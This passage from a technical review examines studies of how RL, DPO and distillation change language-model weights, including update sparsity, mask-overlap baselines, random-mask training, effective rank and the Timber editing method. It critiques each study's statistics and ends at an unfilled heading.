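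The overlap is the share of changed weights that fall inside a mask. If RL changed weights at random, the overlap would equal α, the share of all weights in the mask. Zhu and colleagues found that RL's changes overlapped with the principal mask less than expected by chance and with the low-magnitude mask more than expected by chance. When they removed the low-magnitude weights from the principal mask, the overlap fell further, though shrinking a mask also lowers the overlap expected by chance.

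### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues' explanation has three parts, which they call "gates". A KL anchor limits each RL step, the geometry of the pretrained weights influences its direction, and bf16 precision hides its smallest changes.

The mathematics of the KL anchor starts from an ideal improved model, which scales each answer's probability in proportion to exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β controls how cautious the improvement is. If a small training step brings the model as close to this ideal as it can get, the probabilities move no further than the model's initial distance from the ideal, up to a small error. Distance here is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities.

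A limit on the probabilities then gives a limit on the weights. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly each direction of change affects the probabilities. Suppose that F is at least μ in every direction the update uses, and that the divergence is at most K. Then

½μ‖Δ‖² ≤ K, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ).

The theorems on singular values and principal angles discussed earlier then show that a small enough update barely changes the strongest directions of W.

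These steps are valid under their assumptions, but the assumptions are demanding:

- Each step fits the ideal model as well as possible, whereas real training takes a few noisy gradient steps.
- μ is above zero. If some directions hardly affect the output, μ is tiny and the limit is loose: dividing μ by 100 makes it ten times as large.
- Without a KL penalty, the proof assumes that clipping keeps each token's probability within a fixed range of its old value. In practice, clipping removes the incentive to go further but does not prevent it.

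The bound also covers only one step, and hundreds of small steps in the same direction could still add up to a large change.

The proofs limit the size of an update but don't determine where it goes. Any sufficiently small update, including one from SFT, preserves the strongest directions. The claim that RL avoids principal weights relies on a further argument that updates tend to follow directions of low curvature, where changes have little effect on the output. Zhu and colleagues do not derive this from the training rule, and their analysis leaves out Adam's rescaling. They also do not measure curvature, which would take too much computation. They use principal weights as a substitute because earlier experiments found that disturbing those weights quickly damages a model's reasoning. The evidence that RL avoids principal weights is therefore experimental, even though the paper's title includes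 the word "provably".

### Could small weights explain the pattern?

Small weights change more easily in bf16, so rounding alone would raise the overlap with the low-magnitude mask. It could also reduce the overlap with the principal mask, since principal weights tend to be large.

Yu and colleagues report figures that allow a rough check. Their masks cover 10% of each matrix, so the overlap expected by chance is 10%. DeepScaleR and JustRL are RL-trained models, and each also served as a teacher for distillation. The last column estimates the low-magnitude overlap that rounding alone would produce. This estimate uses only the share of unchanged weights and assumes that weights and changes follow independent bell curves.

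| Training | Unchanged | Principal overlap | Low-magnitude overlap | Estimate from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on fixed answers | 3.1% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10% |
| SFT (DeepScaleR comparison) | 26.6% | 8.8% | 11.8% | 13% |
| RL, JustRL | 34.7% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 15% |
| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 69.8% | 5.8% | 22.6% | 30% |
| RL, DeepScaleR | 77.9% | 5.3% | 29.7% | 39% |
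| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 83.0% | 5.0% | 36.7% | 48% |

Both overlaps follow the sparsity of the update more closely than they follow the training method. The dense JustRL update looks much more like the SFT update than the other RL update. This is partly arithmetic, because when 97% of the weights change, the overlap with a 10% mask must be between about 7% and 10% of all weights.

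The preference for small weights is no stronger than rounding would produce. It is weaker in the sparse updates, probably because Yu and colleagues used the absolute tolerance, which misses many changes to small weights. The overlap between updated weights and low-magnitude weights is therefore not evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates.

The principal overlap is harder to judge. Rounding would bring the overlap in the DeepScaleR RL model close to zero if the principal mask contained the largest tenth of the weights, and would leave it at 10% if the mask were unrelated to weight size. The measured overlap is 5.3%, which a moderate link between the mask and weight size could explain.

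The SFT figures also conflict with the claim by Zhu and colleagues that SFT targets principal weights. In both SFT runs that Yu and colleagues measured, the overlap was slightly below chance, at 8.5% and 8.8%.

Zhu and colleagues also used the masks to choose which weights to train. After 320 RL steps, the 1.5-billion-weight model averaged 57.4% on four mathematics benchmarks when all its weights were trained. Training only the principal half of the layers' weights gave 53.8%, and training only the other half gave 55.4%. A low-magnitude mask covering 59% of the weights gave 56.7%, better than the 55.3% from a random mask covering 74%.

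This suggests that small weights are useful to train, but rounding could again explain the result. Training only large weights would slow learning at the same learning rate, because fewer of their bf16 values would change. Comparing the 32-bit changes in principal weights with those in other weights of the same size would distinguish between the two explanations.

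## Do separate training runs change the same weights?

If fine-tuning always works on the same small part of a model, separate runs from the same starting model should change many of the same weights. Researchers test this by comparing update masks, which mark each weight as changed or unchanged. Any two masks agree somewhat by chance, so the answer depends on how researchers measure overlap and how much overlap they expect by chance.

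### Measuring overlap

Suppose a model has 1,000 weights. Run A changes 300 of them, run B changes 100, and 60 weights change in both runs.

Mukherjee and colleagues use one-sided overlap, the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed. B changed 60 of the 300 weights that A changed (20%), and A changed 60 of the 100 that B changed (60%). The 60 weights are the same in both cases, so the percentages differ only because A changed more weights than B. If each run had picked its weights independently at random, B would have changed 10% of the weights that A changed, because B changed 10% of all weights. Likewise, A would have changed 30% of the weights that B changed. The chance baseline for a one-sided overlap is therefore the share of all weights that the other run changed.

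Jaccard overlap, which Zhu and colleagues use, gives one figure per pair. It divides the number of weights that changed in both runs by the number that changed in at least one, which here is 60/340, or 0.18. If the runs change shares p and q of the weights, the chance baseline is

pq / (p + q − pq),

which is 0.03/0.37, or 0.08, in the example.

For more than two runs, Zhu and colleagues use the consensus ratio, the share of runs that changed a given weight. This measure also needs a baseline. If each of five runs changed a random 60% of a matrix, about 68% of the weights would change in at least three runs and 8% in all five. Finding many weights with high consensus is therefore weak evidence that the runs agree. The stripes in their consensus maps are better evidence, because random changes would not produce them. With random changes, the average consensus in a row of 1,536 weights would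 almost always fall within two percentage points of 60%.

### Changing the seed, the data and the method

Mukherjee and colleagues compared training runs in three ways. In the first two, they trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B with DPO for one epoch, changing either the random seed or the data. The new data paired each correct mathematics answer from PRIME with a randomly chosen wrong one. In the third, they trained the Eurus-2-7B SFT model with DPO and compared the result with the released PRIME model, which was trained from the same SFT model.

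| What differed | Weights changed (run 1, run 2) | Run 1's changes also in run 2 | By chance | Run 2's changes also in run 1 | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

Every overlap is well above its baseline. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model contains a subnetwork that is at least partly transferable between training runs. They suggest finding it with a method that needs less compute, such as DPO, and reusing it in one that needs more, such as PPO. A subnetwork found this way could leave out many of the weights the second method would change, since in their results the DPO run changed only a third of the weights that PRIME changed.

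### The choice of index changes the ranking

The published overlaps are enough to check, with several indices, whether two runs that differ only in their seed are the most alike, as one might expect. The paper does not report the calculations below.

The simplest measure is the observed overlap divided by the chance baseline. This ratio is the same in both directions. It is 60.5/36.7 = 1.65 for the seed pair, 1.83 for the data pair and 2.57 for the pair in which everything differed. By this measure, the pair in which everything differed had the most similar sets of changed weights.

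The phi correlation gives a different ranking. It is the ordinary correlation between two masks written as ones and zeros. If s is the share of all weights that changed in both runs,

φ = (s − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)).

For the seed pair, s is 0.605 × 0.367 = 0.222 and pq is 0.135. The difference is 0.087, and dividing it by 0.367 × 0.633 = 0.232 gives a correlation of about 0.38. The table also lists Jaccard overlap and the excess over chance as a share of the largest excess that the two densities allow.

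| What differed | Observed / chance | Phi | Jaccard | Share of possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1.65 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 38% |
| Data | 1.83 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 48% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 2.57 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 47% |

The seed pair is the most alike by phi and Jaccard, and the least alike by the other two measures. The ratio can go higher for sparse updates because its maximum is 1 divided by the larger density. Two identical masks covering 36.7% of the weights would score 2.7, while the limit for the third pair is 4.3. Unequal densities lower the maximum phi and Jaccard, since a mask covering 15% of the weights can't fully match one covering 37%.

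No index fully removes the effect of density, so comparisons are safest between pairs with similar shares of changed weights. These three pairs don't have similar shares, and the third also starts from a different model. Comparing them therefore can't show whether the seed, the data or the algorithm matters most.

### Other runs from a shared starting model

Yu and colleagues found the same kind of excess when they compared RL with on-policy distillation, and distillation runs with each other. Three of their four pairs started from the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that Zhu and colleagues studied, and the fourth started from a model that also takes images. The phi values are again calculated from the published overlaps.

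| What differed | Weights changed | Overlap in each direction | By chance | Observed / chance | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL or distillation, text model | 22%, 17% | 52%, 68% | 17%, 22% | 3.06 | 0.49 |
| RL or distillation, image model | 12%, 33% | 75%, 27% | 33%, 12% | 2.26 | 0.33 |
| Teacher | 17%, 30% | 79%, 44% | 30%, 17% | 2.60 | 0.48 |
| Training problems | 30%, 30% | 72%, 72% | 30%, 30% | 2.40 | 0.60 |

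Here too, the order depends on the index. The pair with different training problems ranks third by the ratio but first by phi. The two runs in the top row are also related, because the RL-trained model was the distilled model's teacher.

Zhu and colleagues compared five released RL models trained from that same starting point. In the 13th layer, the sets of changed weights in the query matrix had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.58 between pairs of models, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Across all seven matrix types, the average overlap was 0.55–0.60, compared with 0.37–0.47 by chance. They describe the five runs as using disjoint data, but two come from the ProRL project and are listed as using the same mixture of mathematics, coding, science, puzzles and instructions. At least one of the ten pairs is therefore less independent than the description implies.

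The runs in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a study of how to combine RL in several domains, are easier to compare. The researchers trained one SFT model separately on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, using GRPO with the same learning rate for 400 steps each time. Each run changed about 30% of the weights. In the 17th layer, the Jaccard overlap between the sets of changed weights was between 0.45 and 0.48 for every pair of domains and every matrix type, compared with 0.18 expected by chance.

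The mathematics and coding runs overlapped by 0.46–0.48, about as much as the science and tool-use runs (0.45–0.47), even though mathematics and coding have more in common. If the overlap came mainly from shared skills, related domains should overlap clearly more than unrelated ones. The pattern fits better with something that all five runs had in common, such as the starting weights or the optimiser.

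A low overlap can also be well above chance. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compared feed-forward neurons in four models, each trained with RL on a different domain. The researchers picked the 10% of neurons that changed most in each layer. The average Jaccard overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, which they interpret as weak overlap between largely distinct sets. But the expected overlap for random sets of this size is only 0.05. An overlap of 0.19 would mean that two sets share 32% of their neurons, compared with 10% by chance. Relative to chance, this is about as high as the results that other groups take as evidence of a common subnetwork.

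### Why the usual chance baseline is too low

All these baselines for weights assume that every weight is equally likely to change. If some weights are easier to change than others, two runs will overlap more than the baseline predicts, even if they learn unrelated things.

Suppose half of a model's weights change with a probability of 0.60 in any run and the other half with a probability of 0.134. On average, a run changes 36.7% of the weights, as in the seed comparison. If two such runs are independent, the share of weights that change in both is

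(0.60² + 0.134²) / 2 = 0.189,

and the one-sided overlap is 0.189/0.367, or about 51%. The usual baseline is 36.7%. Neither run influenced the other, and they needn't have had any data or goal in common.

In general, if the probability of change varies between weights with mean p̄ and variance V, and is the same for both runs, the expected overlap is

p̄ + V / p̄.

The usual baseline is the first term alone, which is correct only if V is zero. The second term matters more as updates become sparser, because it is divided by p̄.

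In bf16, larger weights need proportionally larger updates to change, as Miahi and Belilovsky point out. Two runs from the same starting model begin with the same large and small weights, so V can't be zero.

A size-matched baseline would correct for this. One would group the weights by starting size, find the share of each group that each run changed, and multiply the two shares to get the expected overlap within the group. Combining the groups would give the overlap expected if the runs shared only a preference for weights of certain sizes. The intervals between consecutive powers of two are natural groups because all bf16 numbers within an interval have the same rounding step.

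The calculation needs only the starting weights and the masks, so it requires no new training. All the studies of weight masks above use the uniform baseline, and no published measurement seems to use a size-matched one.

### How much overlap could weight size produce?

Without the masks, one can still estimate the effect under the assumptions used earlier to predict sparsity from the size of an update. The starting weights and the changes follow independent bell curves, and a weight counts as changed if it moves by more than a fixed percentage of its size. The changes in one run are also independent of those in the other. If each run leaves a share u of the weights unchanged, the share unchanged in both is

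(2/π) · arctan(k² / √(1 + 2k²)), where k = tan(πu/2).

In *To Mix or To Merge*, u = 0.70, so k is 1.96 and the formula gives 0.584. This means 41.6% of the weights change in at least one run. Each run changes 30% of the weights, and the two add up to 60%, so the extra 18.4% must be weights that change in both. The predicted Jaccard overlap is 0.184/0.416, or 0.44, and the measured values were 0.45–0.48.

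The next table gives the same estimate for other results. For Zhu and colleagues, the estimate uses the average density implied by their chance baselines. The last three rows come from a robustness check that varied how much a weight had to change, relative to its size, to count as changed.

| Comparison | Uniform chance | Weight size alone (estimate) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, query matrix | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
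| Zhu and colleagues, output matrix | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Zhu and colleagues, value matrix | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| *To Mix or To Merge*, mathematics and coding, 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| The same pair, 0.5% | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| The same pair, 1% | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The robustness check shows how misleading the uniform baseline can be. As the threshold rose, the overlap predicted by that baseline fell from 0.18 to 0.05 while the observed overlap hardly changed, so the agreement between the runs looked increasingly strong. But the overlap estimated from weight size hardly changes either. It never falls below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, however sparse the updates become, because the weights that still count as changed are mostly the ones closest to zero, and those are the same weights in both runs.

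Weight size could also explain why the most varied pair in the DPO and PRIME comparisons had the highest ratio of observed to chance overlap. Weight size alone would give ratios of about 1.7, 2.3 and 3.3 for the three pairs, and the measured ratios were 1.65, 1.83 and 2.57, in the same order. The estimates are too high because Mukherjee and colleagues used an absolute tolerance, which hides many changes to small weights. Correcting for this in the seed pair lowers the expected one-sided overlap from 63% to about 55%, based on Ding's measurements of weight sizes in Llama 3 8B. The uniform baseline was 37% and the measured value was 60.5%, so weight size would account for roughly three quarters of the excess.

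These numbers are approximate because real weights don't follow a single bell curve and training doesn't push every weight equally hard. Still, in most of these comparisons they leave only a small part of the measured overlap unexplained, so overlap above the uniform baseline is weak evidence of a special subnetwork.

Two training runs can overlap noticeably more than weight size alone would predict. When Yu and colleagues changed only the training problems between two runs, the overlap was 72%. The estimate from weight size alone is 61%, and it should be lower still because they also used the absolute tolerance. Something besides weight size probably made these runs alike, and shared learning is a reasonable explanation because both were learning to imitate the same teacher model.

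But even more overlap than a size-matched baseline predicts wouldn't prove that the runs learned the same thing. Some weights, for example, multiply inputs that are nearly always close to zero, so they receive weak gradients whatever the task. Others may receive unusually consistent gradients because of the model more than the training data. Separating these effects from shared learning would require comparing the runs with others that had nothing useful to learn.

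### Rewriting a layer without changing its function

Zhu and colleagues' experiment with rewritten attention layers tests where the overlap comes from.

One of their changes was a rotation of the value and output matrices. In their notation, each attention head combines value vectors into a result c, which the model then multiplies by Oᵀ. If R is a rotation, one can replace V with VR and O with OR. The head's result becomes cR, and the output is

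cR (OR)ᵀ = cRRᵀOᵀ = cOᵀ,

because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The other change reordered the attention heads, moving the matching parts of Q, K, V and O together. This has no effect on the output either, since the model adds up the heads' contributions.

After training, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the weights changed in an ordinary run overlapped with those changed in two other runs, one on the original model and one on the rewritten model. The overlap with the run on the rewritten model fell to chance level (or below it, according to the appendix) only in the altered layers. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry is the source of the bias.

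The pattern does depend on how the layer's function is expressed as individual weights, but so do the sizes of those weights. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns two neighbouring weights of 0.001 and 0.020 into about 0.0148 and 0.0134. Before the rotation, the first weight needs an update only a sixteenth as large as the second does to change in bf16. Afterwards, both need updates of the same size. If weight size determined the masks, a rotation would therefore destroy the overlap, just as it did in the experiment.

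The overlap would probably drop sharply even if the two models learned exactly the same thing. An update ΔV to the original value matrix has the same effect as ΔV·R in the rotated one, but the rotation spreads a change to one weight over many, so the two masks could look unrelated even though the updates were equivalent. Adam also scales each weight's step separately, so the rotated model's update isn't just a rotated version of the original update.

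Reordering the heads without rotating them would be more informative, because it moves the weights without changing their sizes. After training, one could put the heads back in their original order and compare the masks. If the overlap returned, the pattern would have followed the weights to their new positions. That result would rule out any effect of the positions themselves, but it would fit an explanation based on either geometry or size. To distinguish those two, one would still have to compare weights of equal size.

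### The same positions, but different changes

A mask records which weights changed, but not the size or sign of each change. If one run changes two weights by +1 and +1, and another changes the same two by +1 and −1, their masks are identical and have a Jaccard overlap of 1, but the updates are at right angles, with a cosine of 0.

Something similar seems to happen in RL. For each pair of domains, *To Mix or To Merge* took the weights that changed in both runs and measured the cosine between the two sets of changes. It was positive but modest for every pair. The changes from the three reasoning domains (mathematics, coding and science) were more similar to one another than to those from instruction following or tool use. The changes themselves therefore show how the domains are related, although the masks showed almost no sign of it.

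The exact cosines are uncertain because the researchers projected each set of changes onto 256 random dimensions before comparing them. They were concerned that cosines are hard to interpret in very high dimensions. But the projection adds a random error of about 0.06 (1/√256) to each cosine near zero, which is large compared with a modest similarity. Without the projection, changes to a million weights would have a chance cosine of only about 0.001, so even a small similarity would have been distinguishable from chance.

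*Sparsity Curse* compared updates layer by layer and concluded that independent RL models reinforce different "orthogonal circuit shortcuts" for the same task. This result is compatible with the finding of a shared subnetwork, because runs can change many of the same weights, which are easy to change, and still change them in unrelated ways.

### Comparing directions

Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of each update, which requires no masks. Runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26–0.51, runs on different kinds 0.12–0.22, and random subspaces 0.02–0.04. The random score is an average over matrices of different shapes. If the score is the mean squared cosine of the principal angles, chance is 16 divided by the number of output directions. That gives 0.125 for Qwen's key and value matrices, which have 128 outputs, but only 0.003 for its gate and up matrices, which have 4,864,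 so a score near chance for a key matrix would be far above chance for a gate matrix. Averaged over the seven matrix types, chance is 0.044 for Qwen and 0.023 for SmolLM2, in line with Altaf's range.

These results are better evidence of common structure than the masks, because rounding can't have produced them. Almost every weight changed in Altaf's 32-bit runs, so comparing masks would have been useless. Runs on Wikipedia and on Python code still shared several times more of their strongest directions than random updates would.

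That similarity must come largely from the model and the training method, since the data had little in common. The data also matters, moderately in Qwen and greatly in SmolLM2, where runs on the same kind of data scored about three to four times as high as runs on different kinds. But a shared direction may not reflect what a run was meant to teach. For example, Altaf's DPO update overlapped with a run on preference data with half the labels swapped almost as much as with a repeat of its own run.

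None of Altaf's repeated runs used RL, so they don't show whether the weight updates from separate RL runs share directions. Answering that would require several RL runs from one starting model, with the 32-bit weights saved.

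## Do these measurements show what the model learned?

Suppose one training run adds an update ΔW to a model's weights and another adds −ΔW. The two updates change the same weights, so they have the same sparsity and their masks overlap completely. They also have the same singular values and use the same directions, so they have the same rank. But if a small ΔW makes the model more likely to answer a question correctly, −ΔW makes it less likely. To link a weight measurement to what a model learned, researchers therefore need to alter the training or the weights and then test the model.

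### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that RL changes is enough to reproduce its results. In the retraining experiment described earlier, they froze every weight that full training had left unchanged and kept the data, settings and number of updates the same. They did this with DPO on a Tulu 3 model and with PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

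The models retrained with the other weights frozen did at least as well as the fully trained ones on every test. The retrained DPO model averaged 41.9% over five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3% after full training. The retrained PRIME model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% after full training.

These gains are too small to show that freezing helped. The difference on MATH-500 is 12 problems out of 500, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much. The largest DPO gain, 3.5 points, came on a set of LSAT logic puzzles where the fully trained model scored 21.3%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. The comparison also leaves out the starting models' scores, so it's unclear how much improvement there was to recover.

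A bigger gap is that no run trained an equally large, randomly chosen set of weights. If such a run had done as well, the result would show only that a model can learn by changing a fraction of its weights, whichever they are.

### Would the starting model match too?

Mukherjee and colleagues also argue that retraining almost reproduces the fully trained model itself. Their evidence is that 94.0% of the weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME agree to within 0.00001, and 100% agree to within 0.0001.

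Much of this agreement follows from the design. A weight outside the mask stayed within 0.00001 of its starting value in the full run and exactly at its starting value in the retraining run, so its two final values must count as equal. In the released Tulu DPO and PRIME models, 81.4% and 77.0% of the weights were unchanged at this tolerance. If the retraining experiments were similar, the starting model would already agree with the fully trained one on about four fifths of the weights. Of the weights that retraining could change, about 68% for DPO and 59% for PRIME ended up at matching values. The design doesn't guarantee this agreement, though it is less surprising for DPO, where both runs learned from the same fixed answers.

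The 100% figure is weaker evidence. The paper doesn't compare the starting model at a tolerance of 0.0001, but the learning rate gives a rough idea of what that comparison would show. Both experiments used a peak rate of 0.0000005. At that rate, a weight needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001. If the steps went in random directions, it would typically need about 40,000 steps.

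The formula relating sparsity to update size leads to a similar conclusion. At the strictest tolerance, 76% of the weights in the released Tulu DPO model were unchanged, which implies a typical change of about 0.000012, roughly an eighth of the looser tolerance of 0.0001. Unless some weights moved much further than the rest, the starting model would match the fully trained one on well over 99% of the weights at that looser tolerance. A 100% match at 0.0001 is therefore almost no evidence that the two runs converged.

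### Training a random 1% of the weights

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) nearly supply the missing control in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a network contains a small subnetwork (a "winning ticket") that can match the whole network when trained alone. The researchers picked 1% of the weights in each matrix at random and trained only those with GRPO. They trained three small versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights, on mathematics problems and sorting lists of names.

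Training only the weights selected by a random mask worked at least as well as training every weight for nearly all of the 20 masks tested. Any two masks had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, as expected by chance. Training only the first or last layer worked less well than using a random mask, so spreading the trained weights through the model seems to help. Performance mostly held up with as few as 0.05% of the weights trained and fell sharply at about 0.01%.

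Their explanation is that only a few directions of change matter to the model's output, so almost any random set of weights can produce the changes RL requires. For the 0.5-billion-weight model on the sorting task, they estimate about 44 such directions. This doesn't explain why performance fell where it did, since 0.01% of that model is about 49,000 weights, over a thousand times the number of directions.

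The masked runs also used much higher learning rates. The rate for training 1% of the weights was 0.0001, a hundred times the rate for full training. If a hundredth as many weights each move a hundred times as far, the energy of a step is 100 times as large and its norm ten times as large. So training a small share of the weights was enough when each weight could move much further. Adewuyi and colleagues also saw more training runs collapse with random masks, and they didn't test models above 1.5 billion weights.

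It remains unknown whether a random mask would have worked in the DPO and PRIME experiments, where the learning rate stayed the same. But at least in these small models, the model can also learn the task by changing weights that RL would normally leave unchanged.

### Choosing the weights before training

A mask taken from a finished run is available only after training. Zhu and colleagues instead chose their masks from the pretrained weights alone, using the principal and low-magnitude masks described earlier. They also made a mask that combines all the non-principal weights with all the low-magnitude ones. The scores given earlier are averages over four mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-weight model. The table adds the combined mask and the results after 500 steps.

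| Weights trained | Share of the layers' weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training the principal weights gave the lowest score at both points. Zhu and colleagues also tracked how far each model's outputs moved from the starting model's. The outputs changed most slowly when only principal weights were trained, while the combined mask followed full training most closely. The researchers take this as confirmation that RL works through non-principal and small weights.

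The random mask's result makes the case less clear. It came within 1.5 points, on average, of the combined mask, which has the same number of weights. After 500 steps, nearly all of the gap came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The random mask scored 34.7% there and the combined mask scored 40.3%. On the other three benchmarks, the two models were within half a point.

The small-weight mask is a subset of the combined mask, yet it scored half a point higher after 320 steps and half a point lower after 500. Differences this small therefore mean little, and the tables give no results from repeated runs. The gap between the principal and non-principal halves is larger and appears at both step counts. But the test included no random 50% mask, so we can't tell whether training the principal weights is worse than training an average half of the model. Rounding could also explain part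 of the gap, as noted earlier, because principal weights tend to be large. The test may reflect how easily particular weights move more than where the model stores what it learns.

### Preference training with half the labels swapped

Altaf used DPO to train a small Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the two labels in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. Altaf then tested the models on about 190 new pairs.

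| | DPO | DPO, second seed | DPO, half the labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer in new pairs | 65% | 74% | 51% |
| Norm of the whole update | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Stable rank, as a share of full rank | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| Overlap of strongest directions with the first run | – | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The control's 51% is chance level, so it learned no preferences, but its update is almost indistinguishable from the real ones. For comparison, noise has a stable rank of 0.436. The other rank measures were also nearly the same for the real and swapped runs.

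One possible reason is that these measures ignore sign. For each pair, DPO pushes the model towards one answer and away from the other. Swapping the labels reverses the push but keeps it on the same axis. Two runs could therefore use similar axes but move the model differently along them. The cosine between the complete updates would account for sign.

The control changed only half of the pairs, so the two runs still had a lot in common, and Altaf tested only one model, with half a billion weights. The model also learned the preferences rather weakly in the two real runs. Their average losses were 0.69 and 0.70, while DPO's loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.693, before the model has learned anything. Stronger preference training might change the weights in a more recognizable way, but in this experiment the shape of the update did not indicate whether the model had learned the preferences.

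### Random updates of the same size

Altaf also added a random update to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and tested how the model behaved. The update was of the kind described earlier, which matches the real update's size in every matrix. Another version of the test used an update with the real update's singular values but random directions. The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and the change in the effective rank of the full weight matrices, W.

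| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | – |
| Base plus random update (two draws) | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% |
| Base plus the real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Base plus real update (the instruct model) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

The random updates sharply reduced the model's math performance but barely changed the effective rank of W. Adding random noise to the instruct model had a similar effect, lowering its accuracy from 64.5% to 11.9%. The base and instruct models were tested with different prompts, so the five-point gap between them isn't a clean measure of what post-training added, but this matters little compared with a drop of more than 50 points.

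The most informative version has the same singular values as the real update. Every rank measure of ΔW depends only on those values, so it gives the same result for both updates, even though the real one produces a working assistant and this one produces a broken model. Altaf tested only one model and task, but one such case is enough to show that an update's rank doesn't determine whether it is useful.

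### Does an unchanged effective rank mean that post-training is superficial?

These controls are directly relevant to *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared the base and instruct versions of seven Llama and Qwen models and found that corresponding weight matrices had almost the same effective rank. In one key matrix of Qwen3-14B, for example, it was 935 in both versions. The paper concludes that post-training keeps the structure the model acquired in pretraining and mostly transforms it linearly, which supports the view that post-training is superficial.

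The measurement itself is reproducible. Altaf repeated it for two of the same pairs and found changes of 0.13% and 0.06%. *GRRR* (2026), a study of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, also finds that SFT and RL leave the singular values of W almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behave differently.

A stable effective rank doesn't show that the important directions stayed in place, because rotation doesn't affect effective rank. It also doesn't show that the model changed little, since the random updates that ruined Qwen3-0.6B barely altered its effective rank. As Altaf points out, this doesn't show that post-training is deep either, so we can't use effective rank to tell how deep post-training is.

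Evidence from behaviour may be more useful. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how complex an adaptation a model needs to reach a given level of performance on a task. Pretraining made strong performance possible. Post-training improved performance somewhat, but its main effect was to make strong performance reachable with a much simpler adaptation. This gives "superficial" a testable meaning. However, the models' post-training data included training examples from two of the benchmarks, which could explain part of the effect.

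### Shrinking the weakest directions

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Instruct models usually beat their base models when each gets one attempt at a problem, but they can do worse when each gets many attempts and needs only one correct answer. This suggests that post-training makes answers less varied. Their method, Timber, is meant to restore some variety by moving the instruct model slightly back towards the base model, without any training.

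For each matrix, it rounds the effective rank of ΔW up to a whole number K. It leaves the K strongest directions unchanged and multiplies the singular values of the rest by a factor λ below 1. The table gives each unedited model's average score on five benchmarks and the change in points for each λ. Setting λ = 0 removes the weak directions completely.

| Model | Unedited score | Change at λ = 0 | Change at λ = 0.2 | Change at λ = 0.5 | Change at λ = 0.8 |
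|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.6 | +0.96 | +0.72 | +0.31 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | +0.22 | +0.04 | +0.38 | +0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | +1.37 | +1.71 | +0.32 | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 43.6 | +0.17 | +0.29 | +0.35 | +1.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.1 | +0.30 | +0.75 | +0.37 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.9 | +0.74 | +0.80 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.7 | +0.45 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.52 |

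The results are consistent enough to take seriously. At the recommended λ of 0.2, all seven models improved, by 0.64 points on average. If the edit did nothing and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would rise about once in 128 tries. In a separate test, Qwen3-0.6B wrote hundreds of answers to each problem, and the edited model's advantage grew with the number of answers, as the theory predicts.

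But the main results probably overstate the gains. Wu and colleagues say that they chose λ for each model by its score on AIME 2024, which isn't one of the five benchmarks. In all seven cases, the λ in their main results also has the best five-benchmark average of the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 (tied for the largest model). If AIME scores were unrelated to the other benchmark scores, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. Either AIME scores predict the other scores well, or the benchmark scores influenced the choice of λ. With λ fixed at 0.2, the average gain is 0.64 points instead of 0.88.

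Some of the gains also look like noise. Qwen3-0.6B improved most at λ = 0.8, which changes the model least. Most of that gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, where its score rose from 23.7% to 28.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, and removing the weak directions completely gave 23.4%. For Qwen3-8B, removing the weakest 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the directions gave average scores of 74.3, 74.5, 73.8 and 74.6. This variation is about as large as Timber's gain on the same model.

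### An attempt to replicate the edit

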